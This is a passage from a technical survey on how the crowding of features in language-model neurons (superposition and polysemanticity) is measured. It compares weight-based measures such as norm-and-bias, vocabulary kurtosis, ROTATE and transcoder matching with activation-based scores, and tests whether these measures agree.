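With four features, $\alpha$ is 1 and the bias is zero. With ten, they are about 2.3 and $-4.2$, and with a hundred, about 22.5 and $-506$. As more features share the plane, their directions get longer and the bias gets more negative, so Gurnee and colleagues used the product $b\alpha$ as their indicator. The formula they print for the product is the one for $b$ alone, but $b$ and $b\alpha$ both fall as $n$ grows, so the argument still holds.

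They calculated the product for every neuron in seven Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Neurons with large norms and negative biases were concentrated in the early layers, which suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest. The neurons' activations were consistent with this. Early neurons that detected a specific compound word also responded to many unrelated phrases, while some neurons in the middle layers responded almost only to French text or to Go code.

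We can infer less about single neurons from the derivation. Each of its $n$ ReLU units reads exactly one feature, so all are monosemantic, however crowded the plane is. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the construction describes superposition in the residual stream and has as many neurons as features. They expected neurons that share features to use the same mechanism, but warned that other causes could produce the same weights. In the toy models of Jermyn and colleagues, the monosemantic neurons were the ones with negative biases, which screened out small loadings. A strongly negative product may therefore mark a neuron that reads a single feature from a crowded stream, so the indicator is better suited to comparing layers than to comparing neurons.

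The indicator is now mainly of historical interest because many models have no biases in their MLP layers. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, raise this objection and use activations instead. They score an output $z$ of a neuron by $(z-\bar z)^2/S^2$, its squared distance from the neuron's mean output divided by the variance. The score is high for unusually strong responses, but it averages about 1 for every neuron, so ranking neurons also requires choosing which inputs to compare. Recent weight-based work supplies a list of features, taken either from the vocabulary or from a learned dictionary.

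### Projecting a neuron onto the vocabulary

The output matrix $U$ of a language model has one column for each token in its vocabulary, and the dot product of a residual-stream vector with that column contributes to the token's score. For a neuron with output weights $w$, the list $z = wU$ therefore shows how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses each of the $V$ tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues measure how concentrated this list is by its kurtosis, the fourth standardized moment:

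$$K(w)=\frac1V\sum_{t=1}^{V}\Big(\frac{z_t-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)^4,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $V$ scores. A list that follows a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. With 100,000 tokens, a neuron that promotes 100 of them equally and ignores the rest has a kurtosis of about 1,000.

If the scores average zero, $K(w)$ is $V$ divided by the spread of $z$, so vocabulary kurtosis is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tokens a neuron affects. If we treat the six features of the five-neuron example as a vocabulary of six tokens, neurons 1 to 4 have a kurtosis of 1.5 and neuron 5 has a kurtosis of 3. Neurons 1 to 4 are therefore more crowded by this measure, as they are by spread.

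However, low kurtosis is weak evidence that a neuron has several meanings, because many tokens can express one concept. A neuron that promotes fifty different words for vehicles has one meaning, but it has lower kurtosis than a neuron that promotes only "red" and "transparent". A neuron can also have a single clear function that no small set of tokens expresses, such as tracking how far the text is into the current line.

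Avrahamy and colleagues tested the measure on concept vectors, neurons that Hong and others had found in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B in 2025. Each strongly promotes one concept, and removing the neuron makes the model worse at producing knowledge about that concept. The median concept vector had a higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90 per cent of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95 per cent in OLMo-7B.

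The groups differ clearly, but kurtosis would not make a good detector. If one neuron in a thousand were a concept vector, selecting the tenth of Llama-2-7B's neurons with the highest kurtosis would find about half of the concept vectors, but only one in 200 of the selected neurons would be one. The test is also partly circular, because concept vectors stand out by the clear patterns in their vocabulary projections, and kurtosis measures those same patterns. Avrahamy and colleagues found separately that vocabulary kurtosis in OLMo-2-7B is concentrated in the middle and final layers and rises sharply early in training, so it is a product of training rather than of random weights.

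### Splitting a neuron into several directions

If a neuron mixes several concepts, there may be directions close to its weight vector that each express one of them more cleanly. Avrahamy and colleagues search for such directions, which they call vocabulary channels, with a method named ROTATE. It replaces $w$ by a vector $v$ of the same length and adjusts $v$ to minimize

$$-\lambda\log\big(1+K(v)\big)+1-\cos(w,v).$$

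The first term rewards high kurtosis. The rest penalizes moving away from $w$, because otherwise the search could end at any token-like direction, even one unrelated to the neuron. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

In each run, the method learns a vector $h$ and obtains $v$ by reflecting $w$ in the hyperplane perpendicular to $h$. Such a reflection can turn $w$ into any other vector of the same length, so the search covers all directions. To keep later runs from finding the same channel, the method masks the tokens whose scores lie more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean after each run, so the next run must increase kurtosis using the remaining tokens. It also masks "glitch tokens", which appeared so rarely in training that their vectors have extreme lengths. If these tokens are left in, the search tends to end at them, which shows that a few badly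 trained tokens can distort vocabulary kurtosis.

The researchers ran 50 searches on each weight vector. Combined, the resulting channels reproduced the vector's direction with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Because the researchers chose the number of searches in advance, the number of channels does not show how many features the neuron has.

ROTATE's channels were validated on two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 random neurons from each of two layers per model. A language model described each channel from its top tokens and the texts that matched it best. A language model then wrote 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that did not. A channel counted as faithful if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the fitting texts. The average score was 0.71 and 0.58 in the two Llama layers, and 0.46 and 0.47 in the Gemma layers, compared with 0.17 to 0.25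 for a random baseline. ROTATE scored between 0.49 and 0.60 on a test of how much of the neuron's range of activations the channels explained, where chance was 0.20.

Removing a channel from the neuron's input weights also reduced its response to texts that matched the channel, while leaving other responses largely intact. Two simpler weight-only methods did no better than chance on Gemma. One repeatedly took the top tokens of $wU$ and masked them. The other was a standard algorithm for separating mixed signals. It also maximizes kurtosis, so high kurtosis alone does not make a direction informative about a neuron.

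These results support treating the channels as partial descriptions of a neuron. They do not test whether neurons with lower kurtosis have more meanings. Many channels failed the faithfulness test, so concentrated token scores often do not predict what activates the neuron.

### Loadings from a learned dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a longer list than the vocabulary, and one that can include features with no token of their own. It approximates a residual-stream vector as

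$$x\approx d_0+\sum_i f_i\,d_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction and $d_0$ is a constant. For a neuron with input weights $w$, this gives

$$w\cdot x\approx w\cdot d_0+\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

The loading of feature $i$ on the neuron is therefore $w\cdot d_i$, and the loadings of all the features together estimate the neuron's row of $W$.

Computing spread directly from these loadings does not work well, because a dictionary has far more features than the stream has dimensions. Suppose the stream has 2,560 dimensions and the dictionary has 262,144 features in random directions. A typical feature then has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 to any given neuron, but the squares of all these loadings add up to about 102. If a neuron also matches one further feature perfectly, that feature adds only 1 to this sum, and the neuron's spread is about 9,500.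 Learned directions are not random, but the example shows why researchers discard small loadings.

One method keeps only a neuron's largest loadings. Avrahamy and colleagues used this as a baseline, with SAEs trained on the residual streams of the same Gemma and Llama models, and the selected features scored only 0.33 to 0.49 on the faithfulness test. They took dot products with the SAE's encoder directions, which are used to detect features, rather than with the directions $d_i$ in the formula. An encoder direction that resembles $w$ shows that the neuron and the feature respond to similar inputs, which is not quite the same as the feature driving the neuron.

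### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Transcoders allow a more direct comparison because each of their features has the same form as a neuron, with an encoder direction that reads the MLP layer's input and a decoder direction that writes to the layer's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if both directions closely match those of a single neuron.

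A gated neuron has two input vectors, so they first had to reduce these to one. Write $g$ for $w_{gate}\cdot x$ and $u$ for $w_{in}\cdot x$, so that the neuron's activation is $\sigma(g)\,u$. Strong activations mostly occur when $g$ is positive, and $\sigma(g)$ is then close to $g$, so the activation is approximately $gu$. Its gradient with respect to the input is

$$u\,w_{gate}+g\,w_{in}.$$

This points along $w_{in}+w_{gate}$ when $g$ and $u$ are about equal, and along $w_{in}-w_{gate}$ when $u$ is about $-g$. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these two vectors the neuron's effective encoders and treat every neuron as two features, one for positive and one for negative activations. In three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average gradients at strong activations roughly matched these directions.

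When they plotted the similarity of each transcoder feature to its best-matching neuron, most transcoders had a separate cluster of features with high similarity for both encoder and decoder. They set the boundary at a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis, and note that the best value varies between transcoders. These matches are too close to be due to chance, since two random directions in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

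A threshold like this misses neurons that have many features of similar strength. If the features have orthogonal directions of length 1, the squared cosine similarity between a neuron and a feature is the feature's share of the neuron's squared loadings. These shares add up to at most 1, so no more than two features can reach a similarity of 0.6. In the five-neuron example, neurons 1 to 4 each have a similarity of 0.5 to their four features, so none of these features counts as a match. Neuron 5 has a similarity of about 0.71 in absolute value to each of its two features, so both count. Matching therefore tests for a dominant feature and does not count the features on a neuron.

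### What the matches show

Larger models had a higher share of neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined one layer in each of four Gemma 3 models, two thirds of the way through the model, using transcoders with 262,144 features and a threshold of 0.6. Neuron features made up 5.9 per cent of the dictionary in the 1-billion-parameter model and 37.1 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter model.

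| Gemma 3 model | Neurons per layer | Two features per neuron, % of dictionary | Neuron features at one layer, threshold 0.6 (%) | Average over second half, threshold 0.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6,912 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 4B | 10,240 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| 12B | 15,360 | 11.7 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| 27B | 21,504 | 16.4 | 37.1 | 17.7 |

Most of this rise occurs because larger models have more neurons per layer, while the dictionary stays the same size. The third column shows what share of the dictionary the neuron features would make up if every neuron had exactly two, one for each sign. The averages over the second half of the layers follow this column closely, and Shabalin and Piotrowski give the same explanation for them. The 37.1 per cent figure is an exception, corresponding to about 97,000 features for 21,504 neurons. That is more than four per neuron, so the transcoder for the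 largest model must have learned several near-copies of many neurons at that layer.

The figures do not imply that neurons are less crowded in larger models. Neuron features are active more than ten times as often as other features on average, so they make up a much larger share of activity than of the dictionary. At the layer in question, their share of activity rose from 57.9 per cent in the smallest model to 82.8 per cent in the largest. With the stricter threshold, and averaged over the second half of the layers, it was between 43 and 55 per cent, with no steady trend.

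The pattern across layers was clearer. In eleven of the thirteen transcoders, neuron features accounted for a larger share of activity in the second half of the model than in the first. This fits the earlier finding that Pythia's first layers use the most superposition, and Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic. They also caution that the share in early layers depends on how the transcoder was trained.

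In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the neurons with a match had a median of two neuron features and a mean of 2.5. Usually one feature matched the neuron's positive activations and the other its negative ones. The median is therefore two mostly because gated neurons' activations can have either sign, so it is little evidence of how many concepts share each sign.

A neuron that matches a transcoder feature can still be polysemantic, because the feature can copy the neuron's mixture of meanings. Neuron 5039 in the same layer responds to both "red" and "transparent", and so does its matching feature in one of the transcoders. Another transcoder had a feature for "red" alone. A weighted sum of four neurons' output weights, with neuron 5039 contributing most, reproduced that feature's decoder direction with a similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The coefficients in such a sum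 estimate a column of $W$, since they describe how one feature is spread over the neurons.

The reliability of such estimates depends on whether the dictionary's features are real. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and nearly half of those were neuron features. In a smaller pair, the features that did not match neurons often stayed near their random starting directions, so a neuron's loadings on them partly reflect the starting weights. The result depends on the type of transcoder. In transcoders with 262,000 features and a different activation function, JumpReLU, about 67,000 features reappeared, and only 13,000 of these were neuron features. The researchers have no explanation for the remaining stable features.

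### Neurons represented without a match

A layer can also reproduce the function of a neuron in another layer without having similar weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski demonstrated this in an appendix by training small gated MLP layers to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons. The imitating layers had the same form as the original, so a full-width one could have copied it exactly, but only 72.6 per cent of the original neurons had a match at a threshold of 0.7. The share fell to 28.2 per cent with half as many neurons and to 6.3 per cent with a quarter.

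The narrow layers nevertheless imitated the output fairly well, so the researchers looked for neurons whose effect the narrow layers reproduced without a match in the weights. For each original neuron, they compared the texts on which it was among the 32 most active neurons with all other texts. They measured, in standard deviations, how far apart the layer's outputs for the two groups were along the neuron's output direction. If the narrow layer preserved at least 70 per cent of this separation, they counted the neuron as represented.

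The layer with a quarter of the neurons represented 9 per cent of the original neurons with a match in the weights and 7 per cent without one, so comparing weights missed nearly half of the represented neurons. One of the missed neurons responds to opening parentheses, and no neuron in the smaller layer has a similarity to it above 0.26. Several neurons for other punctuation together produce its effect, and one for dashes contributes the most.

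The 7 per cent figure is less certain than the 9 per cent. When the researchers predicted the original neurons' activations from those of the smaller layer, they explained a median of 86 per cent of the variance for neurons with a match and 62 per cent for those represented without one. The figure for comparable neurons that met neither test for representation was not much lower, at 53 per cent. The experiment also used an MLP layer much narrower than the original, whereas transcoders are usually much wider, so the proportions may not carry over to transcoders.

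### What changes a score without changing the network

A score should not depend on how one writes down the same network. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by a positive constant $c$ and dividing its output weights by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged, but multiplies the norm-and-bias product by $c^2$. This rescaling does not affect vocabulary kurtosis or spread. Pythia uses GELU, which resembles ReLU only for large inputs, so rescaling its neurons preserves the output only approximately.

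A gated neuron has an exact version of this freedom for any activation function, because its output is proportional to $w_{in}$. Multiplying $w_{in}$ by any nonzero number and dividing $w_{out}$ by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the direction of the effective encoders $w_{in}\pm w_{gate}$. Suppose $w_{in}$ and $w_{gate}$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and a transcoder feature has equal overlap with both and a similarity of 0.85 to their sum. Multiplying $w_{in}$ by 10 lowers the similarity to about 0.66, below the threshold of 0.7. The actual gradient keeps its direction because $u$ grows by the same factor as $w_{in}$, so averaging gradients over real inputs avoids the problem. Scaling $w_{in}$ to the length of $w_{gate}$ before combining them also works and needs no data.

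Normalisation raises a similar problem. Before each MLP layer, a transformer rescales the residual vector and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. One can move the gains into the neurons' input weights without changing the network's output, but this can change the direction of the weights. For example, weights $(1,1)$ and gains $(1,3)$ give combined weights $(1,3)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original weights. In models whose normalisation also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, adding the same number to all of a neuron's combined weights changes their length and direction without affecting the neuron's output.

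The appropriate version of the weights depends on where the features come from. If a dictionary describes the residual stream before normalisation, its directions should be compared with the combined weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for transcoders that read the stream at that point. Gemma 3 also applies normalisation after each MLP layer, and its transcoders were trained to predict the normalised output. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore divided the transcoders' decoder directions by the corresponding gain when they compared input-output gradients.

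Vocabulary kurtosis depends on the gain of the final normalisation, which one can likewise move into the output matrix. But adding the same vector to every token's column of $U$ does not change the kurtosis. The addition shifts all the scores equally, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and kurtosis removes this shift by subtracting the mean.

The two input vectors of a gated neuron can also have different spreads without any rescaling. Suppose $w_{gate}$ has a loading of 1 on a single feature, while $w_{in}$ has loadings of 1/2 on that feature and three others. The spread is 1 for $w_{gate}$ and 4 for $w_{in}$. The effective encoders, which are the sum and difference of the two vectors, have spreads of about 1.7 and 4. Avrahamy and colleagues applied ROTATE to $w_{gate}$ because its gating signal is mostly positive, which makes results easier to interpret, but the method applies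 equally to $w_{in}$.

Dictionary size has the largest effect. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with 32,000 features had about 8,100 neuron features, roughly a quarter of the total. The number peaked at about 14,200, or 1.4 per neuron, with 256,000 features, then fell to about 11,500, roughly 1 per cent of the total, with a million. The larger dictionaries therefore mainly added other features. The share of neurons whose output weights had at least one match rose from 78 per cent with 32,000 features to 93 per cent with a million. Larger dictionaries also tend to split broad features into narrower ones, which raises a neuron's spread.

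Initialization also affects how closely a transcoder's features align with neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized a transcoder's encoder directions near those of neurons instead of at random, the share of directions with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11 to 92 per cent. These transcoders reached the same loss as the randomly initialized ones, but faster. Two dictionaries can therefore reproduce a layer equally well but lead to very different estimates of how closely its features align with its neurons.

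## Whether the measures pick out the same neurons

The measures pick out different neurons in the five-neuron example. Most measures that use only a neuron's own row of $W$ rank neurons 1 to 4 as more crowded than neuron 5, but those that use the overlaps between columns rank neuron 5 as the most crowded.

| Measure | Each of neurons 1 to 4 | Neuron 5 | More crowded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 4 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
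| Vocabulary kurtosis, with features as tokens (low = crowded) | 1.5 | 3 | 1 to 4 |
| Strongest feature's share of positive responses, after a ReLU (low = crowded) | 1/4 or 1/2 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Average feature dimensionality (low = crowded) | 1 | 1/2 | 5 |
| Share of the actual squared overlap | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Own squared terms, $q_k$ | 0.375 | 1 | 5 |
| $q_k$ with every row scaled to length 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1 to 4 |
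| Norm times bias | 0 | 0 | tie |

A rank correlation compares how two measures order the neurons. It is 1 if the orders are the same and $-1$ if one is the reverse of the other. The rank correlation between spread and the share of squared overlap is $-1$. This one case proves that a neuron with more features need not have more interference, so the measures do not have to agree.

We can't tell from this example how often the measures disagree in trained networks. Four of its five neurons have the same scores, so the correlation depends entirely on neuron 5's scores. If we assigned the five interference scores to the neurons at random, the correlation would still be $-1$ one time in five.

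An example where the measures agree is just as easy to construct. If we rotate the axes of neurons 1 to 4 so that each neuron carries exactly one of features 1 to 4, every overlap and feature dimensionality stays the same, but the spreads become 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, and their rank correlation with interference becomes $+1$. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists orthogonal features that do not line up with the neurons as one of three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The other two are nonlinear representations and compositional representations without separate features. Both fall outside the linear model that these measures assume, so the measures may disagree in trained networks in ways that no matrix like this one can reproduce.

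### Testing agreement in a real layer

With thousands of neurons, a rank correlation becomes informative, provided that high values mean "crowded" for both measures. Without ties, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{N(N^2-1)},$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons and $d_k$ is the difference between neuron $k$'s two ranks. It gives equal weight to the whole list, whereas someone looking for crowded neurons cares mostly about the top. It therefore helps to compare the top tenths as well.

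*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) compares neuron-ranking methods by the intersection over union of their top lists, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and two measures each select the ten most crowded. If four neurons are on both lists, the intersection over union is $4/16 = 0.25$. Two unrelated measures would share $10\times10/100 = 1$ neuron on average, and would share four or more with a probability of about 0.8 per cent. The agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, but six of the ten neurons on each list are missing from the other.

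In a larger layer, even very weak agreement is statistically significant. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, so the top tenth by each measure contains 1,024. Two unrelated measures would share about 102 of these, with a standard deviation of about 9. An overlap of 130 would be three standard deviations above chance, but 87 per cent of each list would be missing from the other.

The same paper also combines rankings from several methods into a consensus, in which neurons near the top of many lists count most, and scores each method by how well the consensus supports it. This would be risky for crowding, because the result depends on which measures are included. Spread, $e^H$ and the reciprocal of the largest share all use the same squared loadings, so together they would outweigh feature dimensionality without adding much independent evidence.

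Weight norm can also create or hide agreement. In the five-neuron example, scaling every row to length 1 changes the rank correlation between $q_k$ and spread from $-1$ to $+1$.

Depth is another likely source of false agreement. Suppose two layers have equally many neurons, and every neuron in the first scores higher on both measures than every neuron in the second. Even if the measures are unrelated within each layer, their rank correlation across both layers is 0.75, and their top tenths share a fifth of their neurons instead of a tenth. Real scores vary with depth. The norm-and-bias indicator points to the early layers of Pythia, while vocabulary kurtosis in OLMo-2-7B is highest in the middle and final layers. Rankings should therefore be compared within layers.

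### What shuffled weights predict

A comparison also needs a null model, an estimate of how much the measures would agree if the weights had no particular arrangement. This estimate comes from shuffling the weights, which has to destroy the arrangement being tested and keep everything else. Reordering the loadings within each row keeps the spread of each neuron's loadings but assigns them to different features. Giving each loading a random sign changes less, because the size of each feature's loading on each neuron stays the same.

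With random signs, the terms that different neurons contribute to an overlap are as likely to cancel as to reinforce each other. A neuron's expected share of the squared overlap is then exactly $q_k$, which increases with spread if all rows have length 1. Under the null model, neurons with more features therefore have more interference on average, once we control for norm.

For the five-neuron example with scaled rows, the expected shares are 0.375 for neurons 1 to 4 and 0.25 for neuron 5. The actual share is 0 for neurons 1 to 4, because their terms cancel, and 0.25 for neuron 5, so the cancellation accounts for the whole disagreement. Agreement between spread and interference would be unsurprising in a trained layer, but strong disagreement would suggest that training had produced signs that reduce overlap.

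Noise in the scores also limits how well two measures can agree. Suppose we calculate each measure from two separately trained dictionaries, and its two sets of scores correlate at 0.5. If the noise in the two measures is independent, they would correlate with each other at only about 0.5, even if they would agree perfectly without noise. A low correlation between measures is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well each reproduces its own ranking.

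### Weight alignment and activation

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) calculated a weight score and an activation score for the same neurons. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on clustered artificial data. Each cluster $c$ had its own mean $\mu_c$ and its own direction $v_c$ that determined the target value. The networks did not receive the cluster labels.

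The weight score measures how much of a neuron's weight vector $w_j$ lies in the plane of one cluster's two directions:

$$S_j=\max_c\frac{\sqrt{(w_j\cdot\mu_c)^2+(w_j\cdot v_c)^2}}{\|w_j\|}.$$

The researchers called a neuron specialized if $S_j$ was at least 0.9. For gated neurons, both input vectors had to align with the same cluster. The activation score, $M_j$, is the neuron's mean squared activation on that cluster divided by the sum of its mean squared activations on all clusters. With 25 equally likely clusters, a neuron that responds equally to all of them scores 0.04.

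The table gives results for two data sets. The clusters' directions were coordinate axes in the first, while directions of different clusters could overlap in the second. The percentages refer to active neurons, which are the smallest group that accounted for 99.9 per cent of the neurons' total importance to the output. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated.

| Activation function | Specialized, 25 clusters (%) | Their mean $M_j$ | Specialized, 50 clusters (%) | Their mean $M_j$ |
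|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.7 | 0.654 | 22.2 | 0.969 |
| GELU | 77.7 | 0.442 | 74.6 | 0.660 |
| ReGLU | 44.3 | 0.945 | 75.3 | 0.985 |
| SwiGLU | 57.7 | 0.665 | 39.9 | 0.655 |

On the first data set, GELU networks had the highest proportion of specialized neurons but the lowest average $M_j$. On the second, ReLU networks had the lowest proportion of specialized neurons, but nearly all of those responded mainly to their own cluster. When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomized the weights' orientation while preserving their norms in the two relevant subspaces, almost no neurons passed the threshold. The norms alone therefore did not explain the alignment, but the alignment did not guarantee monosemantic responses.

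The first data set also shows how the two scores can differ. A neuron with all its weight along $v_c$ has $S_j=1$, but its $M_j$ is 0.04 because the coordinate along $v_c$ has the same distribution in every cluster, so the neuron responds equally to all of them. A ReLU neuron with a weight of 3 along $\mu_c$ and 1 along $v_c$ also has $S_j=1$, but its $M_j$ is about 0.43 with a bias of zero and about 0.98 with a bias of $-3$. The negative bias suppresses responses to the other clusters, but $S_j$ does not depend on the bias. The toy models of Jermyn and colleagues showed that spread has the same weakness.

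Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that, in an idealized version of early training from very small weights, every ReLU neuron comes to align with a single cluster. They treat monosemanticity as a separate property that the theorem does not cover.

These results only partly test whether the measures agree. The researchers report $M_j$ only for neurons with a high $S_j$, so they give no rank correlation across the whole layer. Some neurons with poorly aligned weights might also respond to a single cluster. Each input belongs to only one cluster, so the experiment does not test interference between features that are active together.

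### Agreement about layers but not neurons

Two measures can closely match on which layers are crowded without picking out the same neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) compared an entropy measure with a weight-norm measure in 100 toy models that differed in sparsity, each with 20 features and 5 neurons.

The entropy measure uses each SAE feature's share of the total activation. The effective number of features, $F$, is $e^H$, where $H$ is now the entropy of these shares. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons, $m$, gives the number of effective features per neuron. The weight-norm measure is $\|W\|_F^2/m$, the inverse of Elhage and colleagues' layer average $D^*$. They designed that average for models with equally important features, so Bereska and colleagues used its inverse only as a baseline.

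Applied directly to the toy models' weights, both measures correlated at 0.99 with the reference values. The researchers then trained SAEs on the models' activations, as a real network would require. The entropy measure still correlated at 0.94, but the weight-norm measure, calculated from the SAE's weights, gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 where the researchers expected 1 to 4. They attribute this failure to the SAE's training penalty, which changes the statistics of its weights.

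The correlation of 0.99 is probably due largely to the models' wide range of sparsity, from 0.001 to 0.999, because greater sparsity raises both measures. In the five-neuron example, the weight-norm measure is $6/5=1.2$. If all six features are equally active and an SAE recovers them, $F$ is 6 and the entropy measure is also 1.2. Although these two measures agree, spread and interference rank the neurons in opposite orders.

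In language models, the measures agree somewhat about which layers are crowded. Bereska and colleagues found that the effective number of features in Pythia-70M was highest in an early MLP layer, which fits the norm-and-bias results for Pythia. These results don't show that the measures pick out the same crowded neurons within those layers.

Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons, may make each neuron carry more features while the layer as a whole represents fewer. Bereska and colleagues applied it to small MLPs trained on three parity problems, each of which was to determine whether the number of ones among four bits is odd. More dropout steadily reduced the effective number of features, by up to half. They cite Marshall and Kirchner, who found that dropout increases polysemanticity because networks spread each feature redundantly over several neurons. The explanation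 fits both findings, but it remains a hypothesis because Bereska and colleagues did not measure the polysemanticity of individual neurons in their networks.

### Activation scores as a yardstick

To settle disagreements between weight measures, we could test which one best predicts how neurons respond. This test requires a trustworthy activation score, and the existing scores also have problems.

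*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) computes a neuron's Polysemanticity Index from the 50 image patches that activate it most. CLIP, a pretrained image model, turns each patch into a vector, and an algorithm sorts the vectors into two to five clusters. Three scores measure how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match the images' class labels, and how clearly CLIP's text model can name each cluster. The index compares each score with a null distribution, converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and multiplies the three values. A neuron at chance level on all three would score $0.5^3 = 0.125$.

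The null distribution for the first score doesn't seem able to show whether the clusters are due to chance. It comes from randomly rotating all the patch vectors together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. The rotated patches therefore form the same clusters with the same separation, apart from differences in where the clustering algorithm starts. Similarly, shuffling the loadings within a row would be useless as a null for spread, because it leaves spread unchanged.

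The index also depends on whether a neuron's meanings have names. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Gupta and Kumar found much higher scores in the last group of layers than in the group before it. Later neurons may be more polysemantic, or their clusters may correspond better to classes and words. The 50 strongest patches can also miss secondary features that produce weaker responses. Such features were common in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues.

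*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested whether 18 metrics for judging descriptions of neurons respond properly when labels are missing or when there are too many. Only five passed, including correlation and intersection over union. Metrics that consider only highly activating inputs were among those that failed. The paper did not test polysemanticity scores, but the same restriction to strong activations affects them, which is another reason for caution.

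Toy models let researchers check scores against a known answer. In *DPMI*, Gupta and Kumar propose a score based on a mixture model that infers its number of components. The score combines that number with how different the components are. On a toy benchmark, it had a rank correlation of 0.755 with the true polysemanticity, higher than those of seven competing scores. In a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, its correlation with an independent answer from Fourier analysis was only 0.255.

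The second correlation had a p-value below $10^{-8}$, but a correlation of 0.255 reaches that level with only about 500 neurons. If the scores and the true values followed a joint normal distribution, their top tenths would share about 53 per cent of their neurons at a rank correlation of 0.755 and about 20 per cent at 0.255, compared with 10 per cent by chance. A score that does well on a toy benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to which neurons are crowded in another network, and an even poorer standard for judging weight measures.

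### Words mistaken for concepts

In language models, activation scores can also count one word as several concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* measured this effect by comparing pairs of sentences whose target words shared a form, a meaning, both or neither. It tested 407 words with several meanings on nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

For each pair, the researchers compared the MLP activations at the target word. In all nine models, the same word with different meanings produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, for instance, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. The researchers summarize the difference as

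$$R_{\mathrm{lex}}=\frac{\text{same word, other meaning}-\text{other word, same meaning}}{\text{same word, same meaning}-\text{other word, other meaning}},$$

where each term is an average overlap. A positive value means that word form contributes more than meaning. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth, so later layers depended less on word form.

The origin of the effect is less certain. The ratio for token embeddings, which represent words before any layer has processed them, was between 0.71 and 0.88. The researchers considered that only a higher ratio inside the model would indicate that the effect is not just inherited from the input. In GPT-2, the ratio starts within this range and falls well below it across the layers, so inheritance remains plausible. The effect would distort overlap scores either way.

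Neuron rankings may be less distorted than the earlier figure of 57 per cent suggests, because that figure counts pairs of inputs, not neurons. The researchers also devised a correction that lowers the polysemanticity scores of neurons that reliably detect a word whatever it means. In GPT-2, the correction reclassified 6.5 per cent of the polysemantic neurons in one layer and 10.4 per cent on average across layers. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because they corrected only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. The correction requires text labelled with the meaning of each word.

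Using different lists of features would make some weight measures appear to disagree with activation scores for reasons unrelated to geometry. A neuron that promotes only the token "bank" has a very high vocabulary kurtosis and so appears monosemantic. But a neuron that responds to the same word could appear polysemantic under an activation score that counts rivers and money as separate concepts. Comparing the two scores therefore tests the lists of features as much as the measures.

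### Disagreement among scores for SAE features

The usual proxies for polysemanticity also "routinely disagree" for SAE features, according to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026). When the true concept directions are known, Mencattini et al. measure a feature's polysemanticity as 1 minus its largest squared cosine similarity to any concept. For the rows of the five-neuron example, this measure gives 3/4 for neurons 1 to 4 and 1/2 for neuron 5, so it ranks them in the same order as spread.

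True concept directions are unavailable in language models, so the researchers looked for a consistency test. They proved that allowing an SAE to use more active features or make larger errors can only lower the minimum achievable polysemanticity or leave it unchanged. They then compared pairs of SAEs in which the first used no more active features than the second and had no larger error. A faithful score should not rate the first as less polysemantic than the second.

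None of nine scores from SAEBench, a standard benchmark, clearly passed. For one type of SAE trained on activations from Gemma, a score based on a language model's descriptions of the features put 89 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. The best score put 35 per cent in the wrong order, compared with the half expected from random scores.

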